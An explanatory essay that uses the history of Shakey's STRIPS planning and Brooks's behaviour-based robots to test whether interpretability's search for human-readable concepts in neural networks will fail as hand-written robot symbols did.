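# Symbol grounding in robotics and the reading of concepts inside neural networks

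## What the comparison claims, and the terms it needs

Symbolic robotics began in the 1960s with the idea that a robot should plan by manipulating something like sentences. Programmers wrote a vocabulary of symbols. A symbol is a discrete token, such as the name BOX-1 or the predicate NEXT-TO, that stands for something and combines with other symbols by rule. Cameras and other sensors supplied the facts, a reasoning program derived a plan, and motors carried it out. The best-known example is Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built in the late 1960s. Such robots worked in rooms that their builders had arranged but mostly failed elsewhere, and many roboticists came to think that nobody could keep hand-written symbols matched to what the sensors picked up.

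Nobody writes the vocabulary of a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network does its task well, and the internal states it ends up using are a by-product. Interpretability is the study of those states, and much of it is a search for ones that match ideas people already have words for, such as a dog, the Golden Gate Bridge or a refusal. Some people see this search as a new form of the old robotics project. The question is whether that project's failure is a reason to expect the search to fail too.

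Spelled out, the argument that it does has four premises, and the last doubles as the conclusion:

1. Robots that ran on human-written symbols failed outside prepared settings.
2. They failed because competent perception and action do not divide the world into the discrete categories that people name.
3. Interpretability assumes that the states of a trained network do divide it that way.
4. That assumption will therefore fail for the same reason.

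Smith (2024), then on Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, comes close to making this argument outright in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The essay likens one popular picture of networks to hand-coded symbolic AI, except that researchers now find the propositions inside a trained network and label them. "There is a reason this didn't work the first time," Smith writes, adding that the reason was not a shortage of if-statements. Smith mostly leaves the actual reason open, apart from appealing to the computer scientist Richard Sutton's view that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex. Premise 2 is an attempt to supply one.

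*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary that doesn't discuss robots, disputes premise 3. It says the idea that AI reasoning runs on processes a person could grasp is "just that: an assumption". It repeats a 2018 remark by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem ages ago. This remark is probably the best link between the robots and the networks, but it supports the comparison less than it seems to, because Hinton was talking about rules. A network could have readable states for "leg", "kerb" and "pushchair" and still combine them in a way that nobody could write down.

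Premise 3 fits what interpretability researchers do better than it fits how they define concepts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) describes the core idea as extracting units that should map straightforwardly onto human concepts. The definitions in the field's literature can be more cautious. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information and adds that it need not have any natural human description. The survey also notes that most research sticks to concepts people readily understand.

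### Harnad's dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, gives the standard account of what can be wrong with a system of symbols. Suppose you want to learn Chinese and have only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. You look up a word and find a string of other Chinese words, and looking those up leads only to more. With enough patience, you could learn to match the strings quickly without ever finding out what a single word means.

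Harnad acknowledged that codebreakers sometimes decipher a dead language from its texts, but they already speak a language and know a good deal about the world. He therefore posed a harder case, in which someone has to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary alone. A computer that has only symbols and rules for manipulating them is in that position, and whatever meaning its symbols have comes from the people who read them.

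*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kennington, 2026) gives a classroom example. University students asked what "red" means answer that it is a colour, which only names the category, or they cite wavelengths and hexadecimal codes. A child learns the word without any of this, by seeing red things while other people call them red.

Harnad's remedy was to connect elementary symbols to the ability to sort things by how they look, sound or feel, and to build the other symbols by combining them. Someone who can pick out horses and stripes, and who hears that a zebra is a striped horse, can recognise a zebra the first time they see one. Harnad proposed using neural networks for the sorting. The two traditions are therefore not simply opposed, since the best-known statement of the problem already had a network underneath the symbols.

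### Two links and two tasks

Grounding, in this sense, is the link between an internal state and the thing in the world it stands for, which is different from the link between the state and a human word. Legibility is the degree to which a person can say correctly, in words, what an internal state stands for and does. A state can easily have one without the other. If somebody carries a box out of the room and the robot's database still holds IN(BOX-1, ROOM-2), any programmer can read the entry, but it is false because nothing in the machine keeps it tied to the box. A network that controls a gripper might have a grounded state that nobody can read, because it reliably tracks a mixture of curvature and surface texture for which no language has a word.

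Writers often conflate linking a machine's symbols to the world with linking them to people's concepts. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), an introduction to systems that combine neural networks with logical reasoning, describes the aim of symbol grounding as linking humans' and machines' high-level abstractions of the world, whereas Harnad meant a link between the machine and the world itself. Stuart Armstrong, in *Syntax, Semantics, and Symbol Grounding, Simplified*, keeps the two separate. In his account, an agent's grounding connects its symbols to its own history of inputs and outputs, while a second agent translating those symbols only needs to know roughly what the first means by "human being". Kambhampati, Sreedharan and colleagues, in *Symbols as a Lingua Franca for Bridging Human-AI Chasm*, find the same split between two independent reasons people want symbols in AI.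 Some want a common language with the machine, and others want abstractions for the machine's own reasoning.

The four-premise argument starts with the link between robots' symbols and the world, where the robots had trouble, but ends with the link between a network's states and human vocabulary, which is the subject of premise 3. A poor match between states and vocabulary also need not be permanent. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues for coining new words where the old ones do not fit, which would make some illegible states legible without changing the network.

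Writing symbols into a machine also differs from reading them out of one. An engineer who writes them in chooses the vocabulary before the robot has sensed anything, and the robot then depends on it. If no sensor routine can reliably decide what counts as a DOOR, the robot stops or collides with something. An interpretability researcher starts after training, when the network already works. If no word fits one of the network's states, the researcher's explanation is worse, but the network behaves as it did before.

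A bad symbol can leave a robot stuck in a corridor. Because a network's behavior doesn't depend on the labels people give its concepts, a bad label does less damage but is harder to notice, and it can stay in a catalogue for years.

### Three diagnoses of the robots' failure

Everything in the argument hangs on the word "because" in premise 2, and there are at least two other explanations of the robots' record.

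Harnad's account suggests that the symbols had no meaning for the machine. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) takes much the same view of classical AI. Rodney Brooks, an MIT roboticist whose own robots worked without a symbolic model of the world, argues that the reasoning program runs the same way whatever its symbols mean, and that the system makes sense only to an observer who knows from experience what they refer to. If the problem is missing meaning, a trained network might avoid it, provided that training ties its states to something. It wouldn't matter if the English labels meant nothing to the network, since they are there for the reader.

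Perhaps, though, the symbols were good enough, and keeping them linked to the sensors took too much work. Whenever a door opened, some stored statement became false, and the robot had to detect the change. Brooks argued that the world is its own best model because it is always exactly up to date. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review of Brooks's work, quotes the related view that the world changes too fast for people to patch a system's representations by hand. If maintenance was the problem, the warning for neural networks is about the labels people give their internal states. A network computes these states afresh from each input, so it has no stored database of that kind to update, but the labels can become outdated. Barez and colleagues report that the directions a network uses drift during training, so a description made for one saved version of a model may not fit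 the next.

Premise 2 depends on the wrong-units diagnosis. Brooks gives the example of a classic planning puzzle in which a monkey must reach some bananas. The usual description of the scene lists the boxes, the bananas and which objects are above which. A robot that had to decide whether the bananas were rotten would need a different description, and no general-purpose list of named objects would serve both tasks. If the wrong units were the problem, better sensors would not have helped, and a network that performs well may do so precisely because its states track distinctions that people never made.

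These explanations are compatible, and Brooks seems to have held something like all of them, but they lead to different predictions about robots. If the obstacle was the work of maintaining the link between symbols and the world, symbols should start to work once engineers find an easy way to automate that link. If the symbols lacked meaning, a robot that learns its categories through its own sensors should outperform one given the same categories ready-made. If the named categories were the wrong units, robots that keep them should stay stuck however good their sensors become.

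### What there is to read inside a network

A network computes with lists of numbers. Its activation is the set of numbers it computes at some point while processing one input, and a neuron is a single hidden unit, whose activation is one number. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, much of the research concerns the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth it equals the initial encoding of the input plus whatever the layers have added so far. A feature is a property that the network represents, and researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations. (Usage varies. Barez and colleagues reserve the word for representations of concepts that people can interpret, which builds legibility into the definition.)

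Take a toy network whose activations have three numbers, and suppose that the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length 1, stands for "dog". Some picture produces the activation h = (2, 1, 3). To find out how strongly the feature is present, project h on d, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

$$d \cdot h = 0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 3 = 2$$

Steering means changing the activation along such a direction and watching what the model does. Adding 5d gives (5, 5, 3), whose projection on d is 7. If the network then starts describing dogs, that is evidence that it uses the direction, which correlation with dogs alone would not provide. The arithmetic doesn't involve the word "dog", which is a label, a short description that a person or another model attaches to the direction.

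Suppose the toy network already uses its three neurons for "night", "bread" and "rain". A three-dimensional space has room for only three directions at right angles to each other, so a fourth must overlap with at least one of them. A picture with only a dog in it, at strength 5, gives (3, 4, 0), so the second neuron reads 4 even though the picture contains no bread. Someone who studied that neuron alone would find that it responds to both bread and dogs, and would call it polysemantic. The steering also had the side effect of raising "bread" from 1 to 5.

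Superposition is the hypothesis that real networks do this on a large scale, storing more features than they have neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. With thousands of dimensions, the overlaps can be far smaller than in the toy case. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because they can arise even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own.

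Researchers can find a direction in several ways. One is to take the difference between a model's average activations on prompts it refuses and on matched prompts it answers. Another is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns many directions at once. To judge whether a direction's label is justified, Ronge and colleagues borrow two conditions from the philosopher Timo Freiesleben: the labelled part of the model must activate when the concept occurs in the input, and manipulating that part must change the role the concept plays in the output. For a network trained on text, the input is text, so a direction could meet both conditions without anyone having shown a link to the things the text is about.

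These terms separate a modest version of premise 3, that networks represent some or many features as directions, from an ambitious one, that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Smith accepts the first and doubts the second. Monosemanticity is the further assumption that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. Smith's counterexample is the counter in a program's loop, which has a precise job in the computation but corresponds to nothing in the input or the output. A researcher can still look for one worrying state in a model that contains many such counters, but they prevent anyone from certifying the model as safe by checking a complete catalogue of its features.

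Even a complete catalogue would not be a symbol system, because symbols also combine by rule. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate the difficulty with small vectors. If "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then adding them gives (2.6, 1.5) for "dogs jump". But addition ignores order, so "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same vector. They hypothesise that networks avoid this problem by binding each word to a role, such as subject or object, and that networks come to do this without being designed to. When they replaced the internal vectors of several networks with vectors built explicitly this way, the networks' behaviour stayed largely the same. This result is close to the opposite of what premise 4 predicts, although the large language models in these tests were working on arithmetic,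 logic, code and sentences, which all consist of symbols already.

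## Shakey, the robot that planned in logic

Shakey was a cart about the size of a small refrigerator, and got its name because its television camera shook whenever it moved. The Stanford Research Institute (SRI) ran the project from 1966 to 1972 and built two versions. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the technical reports on the second, far more capable version, which SRI completed in 1971.

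Shakey's software followed a sequence that roboticists call sense, model, plan, act. The model was a database of statements in logic. The sensing programs updated the database, the planner read it, and the program that carried out the plan checked the database after each step.

### Rooms built to suit the robot

In 1966 SRI wanted a machine that could "function independently in realistic environments". It planned little research on vision because it expected existing methods to be good enough. But very few existed, according to *Shakey*, a retrospective written partly by members of the team (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017). SRI wrote some vision programs of its own and made the rooms easy for the robot to see.

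One of the reports that Nilsson reprints calls Shakey's environment "real, but contrived". The rooms held only large boxes and wedges with flat faces, which SRI painted red, grey or white so that the camera could pick out the edges between the faces. The builders first used black for contrast, but the range-finder needed reflected light. They switched to red, which looked fairly dark to the camera and still reflected enough light for the range-finder. They chose floor tiles without visible markings and ran a dark baseboard along the light walls. Evenly spaced ceiling lights removed most of the shadows.

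Besides the camera and range-finder, Shakey had seven "catwhiskers", switches that closed when something touched them, and a pushbar that distinguished light contact from hard contact. A radio link connected these sensors to a mainframe computer, which did the computing.

### From a picture to a predicate

In SRI's main experiments, the model began with 170 statements about seven rooms, their walls and doors, three boxes and the robot. INROOM(BOX2, RCLK) meant that box 2 was in the room with the clock on the wall. UNBLOCKED(DPDPCLK, RCLK) meant that nothing in the clock room blocked the door to the computer room.

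People chose all of these predicates, and some had technical meanings that an English reader wouldn't guess. Any rectangular area counted as a room, including a hallway. Any opening between two adjoining rooms counted as a door, even if it took up a whole wall and nobody could close it.

The sensors' main job was to correct the model. Shakey's control program never asked for a general description of a scene. It called special routines that answered narrow questions, such as whether a path was clear. The routine for locating a box worked like this:

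1. Point the camera at the spot where the model says the box is.
2. Use the model to calculate where the wall meets the floor in the picture, and erase everything above that line.
3. Divide the rest into regions of similar brightness, and pick out the floor by its area, shape, brightness and position.
4. Choose the regions next to the floor that are most likely to be faces of the box.
5. Find the box's lower corners, work out where on the floor they must be, and store the coordinates.

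The routine treats a large patch that borders the floor near the middle of the picture as a box. This works in a room that contains only boxes and wedges, but the routine has no general concept of a box. In *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy and Hayes (1969) had noted that ordinary language is adequate for stating facts like "John is at home" but can't express what people know about how to recognise a particular face. Shakey's facts were recorded in predicates, while its knowledge of how to recognise things was in the code of its vision routines.

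The routine also had to identify which box it had found. If the model listed the room's contents as unknown, the routine gave the box a new name. If the contents were known, it used the name of the nearest object already in the model. So if someone had put a fourth box in the clock room, the routine would have recorded that one of the original three had moved.

### One operator in full

The planner was called STRIPS, short for Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe each available action by an operator with three parts. The precondition must be provable from the model before the action can start. The delete list names statements that may stop being true, and the add list names statements that become true. Writing ATR(m) for "the robot is at m", the operator for pushing object k from place m to place n is:

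- **push(k, m, n)**
- Precondition: ATR(m) and AT(k, m), so the robot and the object must both be at m
- Delete list: AT(k, m) and ATR(m), because both leave m
- Add list: ATR(n) and AT(k, n), because both arrive at n

A second operator, goto(m, n), does the same for the robot alone. Its precondition is ATR(m), and it deletes ATR(m) and adds ATR(n).

Suppose the robot is at a, three boxes are at b, c and d, and the goal is to have all the boxes in one place. STRIPS first tries to prove that the goal is already true. The proof fails, but the unfinished proof could go further if the model contained AT(BOX2, b). The add list of push can supply that statement, so STRIPS selects push(BOX2, m, b). Its precondition, that the robot and BOX2 are both at some location m, becomes a new subgoal. BOX2 is at c, so the robot has to get to c, and goto can take it there from a. STRIPS then applies both operators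 to the model and returns to the original goal.

| Step | Robot | BOX1 | BOX2 | BOX3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c | d |
| goto(a, c) | c | b | c | d |
| push(BOX2, c, b) | b | b | b | d |
| goto(b, d) | d | b | b | d |
| push(BOX3, d, b) | b | b | b | b |

Suppose that before the robot sets off, somebody moves BOX2 from c to a far corner. AT(BOX2, c) is still in the model but is no longer true of the room. STRIPS produces the same plan, since it uses only the model. If a program simply ran the four steps and updated the model from the lists, the robot would drive to c and then to b, pushing nothing. The update would replace the false statement that BOX2 was at c with a false statement that it was at b. After the last step, STRIPS could prove that all three boxes were together, even though BOX2 was still in the far corner.

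The real Shakey had some protection against this. To push a box, it rolled forward until a front whisker touched the box, and the routine failed if no contact came within a set distance. The camera routine could correct the recorded position of a box that was slightly out of place, but it needed to see at least two of the box's lower corners, so it couldn't find a box that had been moved to the other end of the room.

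### The frame problem and its price

BOX1 stays at b throughout the table, though there is no rule to keep it there. In the logic that McCarthy and Hayes proposed for reasoning about actions, you couldn't conclude this without one. Each fact in their logic holds in a particular situation, and an action produces a new situation about which you know only what the axioms imply. If a red robot moves from A to B, an axiom about moving implies that it is now at B. To prove that it's still red, you need another axiom, that moving doesn't change colour.

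This is the frame problem. A complete description needs roughly one extra axiom for each pair of an action and a property it doesn't change. Shakey's later model had eight operators and about thirty predicates, so it would have needed around two hundred of these axioms, and the theorem prover would have had to work through them at every step of a plan. Cordell Green's earlier planner at SRI did everything by theorem proving. According to Fikes and Nilsson, the frame problem kept it from solving nontrivial problems, and it never solved this version of the three-box task. *The Frame Problem in Problem-Solving Systems* (Raphael, 1970), from the same group, sketched several approaches and said that SRI had no solution to present.

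STRIPS avoids the extra axioms by assuming that an action changes only the facts in its two lists. BOX1 stays at b because the operator for pushing BOX2 doesn't list BOX1's location. This made planning practical, but whoever writes an operator has to foresee every side effect.

Fikes and Nilsson's system, STRIPS, could handle some side effects automatically. NEXTTO(BOX1, BOX2) follows from the positions of the two boxes, so STRIPS stored it with the statements it depended on and discarded it when one of those disappeared. Other side effects were easier to miss. In the operators that Nilsson reprints, the lists for pushing a box to given coordinates mention positions and neighbours but not doors. Going by those lists alone, the robot could push a box in front of a door and STRIPS would still count the door as unblocked.

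SRI's reports describe a worse case. The system could store a plan in general form, with variables in place of particular boxes and places. One plan was to push one object to one place and a second object to another. If STRIPS reused it with the same box in both roles, it would conclude that the box was in two places at once. The report calls this an "embarrassment", and the fix was to require that the two objects be different.

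In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) called their solution to the frame problem "vague and flawed". They added that STRIPS assumed actions were instantaneous and happened one at a time, and that nothing changed unless the plan changed it. The last assumption failed when a colleague carried a box through the room.

### Carrying out the plan

SRI therefore needed a program, PLANEX, to compare the plan with what happened. PLANEX kept a table of the facts that each remaining step relied on. After every action, it checked whether the goal was already true. If it wasn't, PLANEX worked backwards through the plan, checking whether the facts needed for the last step were true, then those for the last two steps, and so on. It ran the latest step that could work, so it skipped steps that had become unnecessary by chance and repeated steps that had failed. If nothing in the plan could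 work, it called STRIPS to make a new one.

In an experiment that SRI later filmed, Shakey had to use BOX2 to block the door between the clock room and the computer room. Its route led through a room whose contents were listed as unknown in its model, and the experimenters put a box in front of the door that Shakey was about to use. The model still listed this door as unblocked, so that single predicate was false.

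A vision routine found that the path was blocked. It measured the obstacle, named it BOX3 and recorded that it was blocking the door. It also assumed, "perhaps optimistically", that BOX3 could be pushed. PLANEX then found that the same general plan would work with another door, and sent Shakey through the computer room. For a second task, clearing the door that BOX3 blocked, STRIPS reused the first four steps of the stored plan and added only one new action.

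This is a success for the symbolic approach. PLANEX could swap one door for another because the plan was made of separate symbols with variables in the right places. The recovery also depended on the vision routine, which happened to check the one thing that had changed, in the one room where the model allowed for unexpected changes.

Shakey was slow. STRIPS took 66 to 123 seconds of computing time on each of the three test problems in the 1971 paper. The camera needed about ten seconds to warm up before each picture, because leaving it on would have drained the batteries. Moravec (1998), in *Shakey the robot*, says that on "a very good day" Shakey could make and carry out a block-pushing plan over a period of hours. Edward Feigenbaum, another AI pioneer, doubts in the 2017 retrospective that Shakey travelled a kilometre in total.

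### Three ways to fail

Some of Shakey's problems had little to do with symbols, though people often cite the robot as evidence that symbols can't be kept connected to the world.

Many of Shakey's problems came from vision. One routine checked the floor ahead for changes in brightness, which could indicate an obstacle. At steep camera angles, it detected the texture of the supposedly unmarked tiles and raised false alarms. The programmers changed it to ignore short edges, but shadows and reflections could still cause errors. Pictures of ordinary corridors were harder to interpret. In one, the program that divided pictures into regions merged the floor with the left-hand wall.

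Richard Duda, who wrote up the vision work in 1970, proposed labelling all the regions of a corridor picture together, using fourteen labels such as floor, door, doorknob and thermostat. Rules about which labels could be neighbours would exclude impossible combinations. In his example, with invented scores for ten regions, choosing the best-scoring label for each region separately got half of them wrong, and the neighbour rules corrected them. But Duda had no obvious way to detect a region that was part floor and part wall, which, like a polysemantic neuron, has no single correct label.

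Search would have been a problem even with perfect sensors. The three test problems were small enough that STRIPS examined at most 21 subproblems, but Fikes and Nilsson warned that for goals much further from the robot's known abilities, the number of combinations would make a solution unlikely. The plans also weren't always sensible. To turn on a light switch (in simulation, since Shakey couldn't climb), STRIPS had the robot climb onto a box, climb off again, push the box to the switch and climb back on.

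The link between symbols and sensor data can fail even when the camera measures everything correctly. A sharper camera won't help if the routine finds the exact corners of a new box but stores them under the name of an old one. PUSHABLE(BOX3) was a guess that no picture had confirmed. Shakey's position also became less certain with every movement, so the model stored an estimated error with it. When the error grew too large, the robot stopped to photograph a door frame or the corner of a room and corrected its estimated position. PLANEX had no comparable check on the sensors, so it treated a false report as a change in the room.

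Nilsson's collection doesn't record how often each kind of failure stopped the robot, so it's hard to say which mattered most. Of the three explanations for the robots' record, the maintenance one seems to fit Shakey best, because so much of its software existed to keep the model up to date. Shakey is poor evidence that named categories are the wrong units for perception and action, because SRI had painted and lit the rooms so that "box" and "door" would be the right units, and within those rooms they mostly were.

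### What outlived the robot

The project ended in 1972 because its funders had turned to other work. Kuipers and colleagues say that Shakey never met its builders' original aims, some of which took decades to achieve and some of which have still not been met. They also call Shakey the first mobile, intelligent robot, and the first system to combine AI software with physical hardware.

Several of its methods lasted much longer. To find Shakey short routes around obstacles, Peter Hart, Nilsson and Bertram Raphael invented A\*, a search procedure that ranks each point by the distance travelled so far plus an estimate of the distance left. The Mars rover Curiosity uses a descendant of A\*. Duda and Hart's version of the Hough transform, a way to find straight lines in images, helps cars detect lane markings. In 2017 most planners still used STRIPS-style preconditions and effects, although some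 later ones learn their symbols from sensor data.

Nilsson's list of the project's main achievements also includes its layered control software, error-recovery methods and adaptive grid maps, but not the routines that determined which box was BOX2.

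## Brooks's robots, which worked without a symbolic model of the world

Rodney Brooks started building mobile robots at MIT in late 1984. SRI had painted and lit Shakey's rooms to suit its camera, and Brooks refused to do anything similar. His robot "must operate in the same real world that we inhabit", he wrote in *A Mobile Robot Project* (1985). In the same paper he still planned to use models, including maps of how places relate to each other and explicit models of every uncertainty.

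Soon afterwards, Brooks developed the design that made him famous. At the time, most AI researchers divided a robot's software into sensing, planning and execution, as SRI had done. Gat wrote in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) that Brooks's alternative "touched off a firestorm of interest" in autonomous robots.

### Allen, one layer at a time

Brooks described his design, the subsumption architecture, in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (1986). Each layer of the software connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. The programmer gets one layer working, then adds another that can override some of the first layer's signals while the first keeps running. Brooks planned eight levels. The first three were avoiding contact, wandering and exploring, and the later ones included mapping, reasoning about the world and making plans to change it.

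The first robot, Allen, ran the first three control layers. It measured distances with sonar and used odometry to estimate how far it had moved from the turning of its wheels.

The first layer treats every sonar echo as a force that pushes the robot away and weakens with the square of the distance. If echo *i* comes from distance *r*, in the direction of the unit vector *u*, the total force is

$$F = -\sum_i \frac{u_i}{r_i^2}$$

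When the total was large enough, the robot moved in that direction. A separate reflex stopped it if something was directly ahead. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, and then moved away.

Suppose there is an obstacle 1 metre ahead of Allen and a wall 2 metres to its left. If we write each force as (forward, right), the obstacle contributes (−1, 0) and the wall contributes (0, 0.25). The sum is (−1, 0.25), so Allen moves backward and slightly to the right.

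The second layer picks a random heading about every ten seconds. If it picks (1, 1), it adds the avoidance force to get (0, 1.25) and sends this in place of the first layer's output. Allen now moves directly to the right. The stop reflex still works.

The third layer looks for distant places and steers Allen toward them. When it finds one, its desired heading replaces the random heading in the sum. If the place is straight ahead and the desired heading is (1.5, 0), the sum is (0.5, 0.25), so Allen moves forward but veers right. The lower layers don't report the veer, so the third layer detects it through odometry and corrects the heading.

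Nothing in these sums stands for a box or a wall as such. If somebody removes an obstacle, the next echoes produce a different force, and Allen has no outdated statement to delete. The frame problem doesn't arise, because Allen never predicts what its actions will leave unchanged.

In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks says that on comparable tasks, Allen did better than the Stanford Cart, an earlier robot that built world models, and used much less computation. He doesn't make this claim about Shakey, which did a different kind of task. He notes that Shakey couldn't have done what Allen did, but that Allen couldn't have blocked a particular door with a particular box.

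### Herbert's cans and Genghis's legs

Jon Connell, a member of Brooks's group, programmed a more ambitious robot, Herbert, to wander through offices, take empty soda cans from people's desks and bring them back to where it had started. Its behaviours exchanged no messages, and it kept no information for longer than three seconds.

Picking up a can therefore depended on a chain of events in the world:

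1. A laser scanner found something shaped like a can, and the robot turned until its arm was lined up with it.
2. The arm's routines monitored the wheels. When the wheels stopped, the arm began to search.
3. The arm's own sensors located the can and guided the two fingers to either side of it.
4. The can broke an infrared beam between the fingers, which made the hand close.
5. The closed hand made the arm retract.

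If someone put a can in Herbert's hand, the robot grasped it and carried on, because no part of the program depended on the steps happening in order. To get home, Herbert used rules such as turning left after going south through a doorway. It had one set of rules for an empty hand and another for a full one, and the distance between its fingers determined which set applied.

Brooks reports tens of successful trials of finding cans, more than a hundred of picking them up, and many hours of navigation. Herbert did the whole job once. Brooks blames the hardware, because its chips worked loose at least every fifteen minutes on average. This is good evidence that the separate skills worked, but very weak evidence that they could work together.

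Genghis, the best documented of the robots, had six legs and weighed about a kilogram. In *A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (1989), Brooks describes its controller as a network of 57 simple machines, each with a few stored numbers and timers. He added them in eight steps and never changed what was already there.

Thirty-two of the machines are enough for walking. One signals the legs to lift in a fixed pattern. Whenever a leg is up, a reflex swings it forward. Another machine adds up how far forward or back all six legs are and adjusts them until the total returns to zero, so when one leg swings forward, the others push back and the body advances. Another reflex lowers the raised leg. No machine stores the body's position or plans where a foot should go.

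The other 25 machines deal with rough ground, obstacles and people. Brooks tested some of them by having Genghis walk over a single obstacle 5 centimetres high. With the basic walk, the standard deviation of the pitch readings was 3.59. It fell to 2.33 when he added machines that eased off any leg under too much force, and to 1.92 after he added two that responded to steep pitch. The last machine let Genghis follow someone walking slowly by shortening the backward stroke of the legs on whichever side the infrared sensors detected more activity.

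Genghis has no symbolic model, but it is quite legible, which is unsurprising because Brooks wired its finite state machines himself. He gave them names such as "leg down", "feeler" and "steer", and he could switch off individual machines among those he added later to check whether each did what its name suggested.

### Why Brooks gave up the stored model

Brooks used the monkey and its bananas to argue that the right description of a scene depends on the task. In *Intelligence Without Reason* he applies the idea to single objects. Shakey's vision routine had to decide whether the box in front of it was BOX2 or a new one. By contrast, Pengi, a game-playing program by Philip Agre and David Chapman, had no symbol for bee number 27 in its game. It had only a symbol for the-bee-that-is-chasing-me-now, which might refer to a different bee from one minute to the next. This was enough for Pengi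 because it only had to get away, but a robot sent to fetch BOX2 would need to know which box was BOX2.

Brooks also thought that researchers did the hard part themselves when they gave a program its predicates. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, he complains that they state the facts in a formal language and assume that "the vision guys in the white hats down the corridor" will one day supply the same facts from a camera. The complaint is slightly unfair to SRI, which wrote its own vision routines, though only for rooms that it had simplified. Brooks's *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) proposes dividing a robot into activities that each connect directly to the world, so that no module has to pass another a description of the world.

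A trained network has to do this abstraction itself, but anyone who chooses in advance which concepts to look for in it is again doing some of the abstraction.

A more practical argument against a world model is the work needed to build and maintain it. Brooks said that Shakey and similar robots spent most of their computing time on perception and building the model, and relatively little on planning and acting. The Stanford Cart's model failed because shadows moved with the sun and upset the cart's estimate of its own position. A robot can avoid much of this work by checking its sensors whenever it needs a fact, as long as what it needs to know is within their range.

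Brooks also appeals to evolution. Insects appeared about 450 million years ago, while people have had writing for less than 5,000 years. He infers that reasoning is fairly simple once an animal can move around and sense what it needs to survive. He considers the alternative explanation that symbols sped up evolution, and replies that symbol-based robots had performed worse than his own. This reply isn't very strong, since the two kinds of robot had mostly done different tasks.

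### "Partial models of the world"

In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks rejects "traditional Artificial Intelligence representation schemes" and explicit representations of goals, but he allows "representations which are partial models of the world". Many readers thought he was saying that a robot needs no representations at all, a criticism he calls "invalid".

Brooks illustrated this with Toto, a robot that Maja Matarić programmed to wander around offices and build a map. Its lower layers followed walls and detected landmarks such as corridors and clutter. Above them was a network of identical nodes. When the robot detected a new landmark with enough certainty, a free node allocated itself to that landmark and formed links to the nodes for neighbouring places. To send Toto somewhere, a person pressed a button that excited the node for the destination. The excitation spread along the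 links to the node for the robot's current location, where it provided a recommended direction of travel.

These nodes are representations by any ordinary standard, because they carry information about places and the robot uses that information to reach them. The programmer didn't decide which node would stand for which corridor. After Toto had wandered for a day, you could work out what a node stood for by recording where the robot was whenever the node became active, then check your answer by exciting the node and seeing where Toto went. Interpretability researchers do much the same when they look for what activates a feature and then use it to steer the network.

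In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), David Kirsh points out that Brooks's robots were full of wires whose signals varied with edges, hand movements and other things in the world. If that is enough for representation, Kirsh says, then Brooks accepts representation too. Kirsh thinks Brooks is really objecting to symbols that can be combined and manipulated.

The philosopher Vincent Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, thinks Brooks's target was central control. Brooks had written that the most one could say of his robots was that "one number is passed from a process to another", and denied that such numbers were even implicit representations. Müller replies that the number 20 in a register looks like a representation to us while the setting of a circuit does not, but that this has no bearing on whether either is one. He also argues that classical programs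 and Brooks's robots are equally free of representations, because their states mean something only to the people who made them. This stronger claim depends on whether a state can have the function of representing something without a person assigning it that function, a question Müller leaves open.

A feature in a neural network looks much more like one of Toto's nodes than like an entry in Shakey's database. Brooks's position is therefore compatible with finding such features, though it counts against expecting the network to contain a central store of sentences about the world.

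### What the robots didn't do

Kirsh's main objection is that an agent can act intelligently without concepts only when the current scene contains enough cues and a wrong move does no lasting harm. He grants that a surprising amount of intelligent activity needs no concepts. In a jigsaw puzzle, for example, a player with a trained eye can see from the pieces whether a move is right and never has to think ahead.

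Making tea for guests, by contrast, requires working out how many cups to put out and whether there is enough water, and stacking the tray so that it can be carried safely to the parlour. Kirsh also lists predicting what other people will do, preparing for things beyond the range of the senses, following advice, solving problems, and most uses of language. If you hear that a friend has broken both legs, you expect to see them on crutches and can recognise them from a distance. This requires a lasting idea of a particular person whose properties can change.

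He makes a similar point about learning. A hand controller tuned to a streak of red and a shiny circular surface may pick up Coke cans very well, but this won't help it pick up coffee cups. For that, it needs a more abstract description of what the two objects have in common.

When critics said his approach couldn't do a particular task, Brooks generally replied that nobody complains when a medical expert system can't climb mountains. He argued that advocates of symbols were allowed to work step by step, so he should be too. After Kirsh finished revising his article in January 1988, Toto gave this answer some support by showing that a robot without a central model could handle a destination out of sight and even recover from getting lost. Toto didn't show how a robot could take advice or lay a tea tray.

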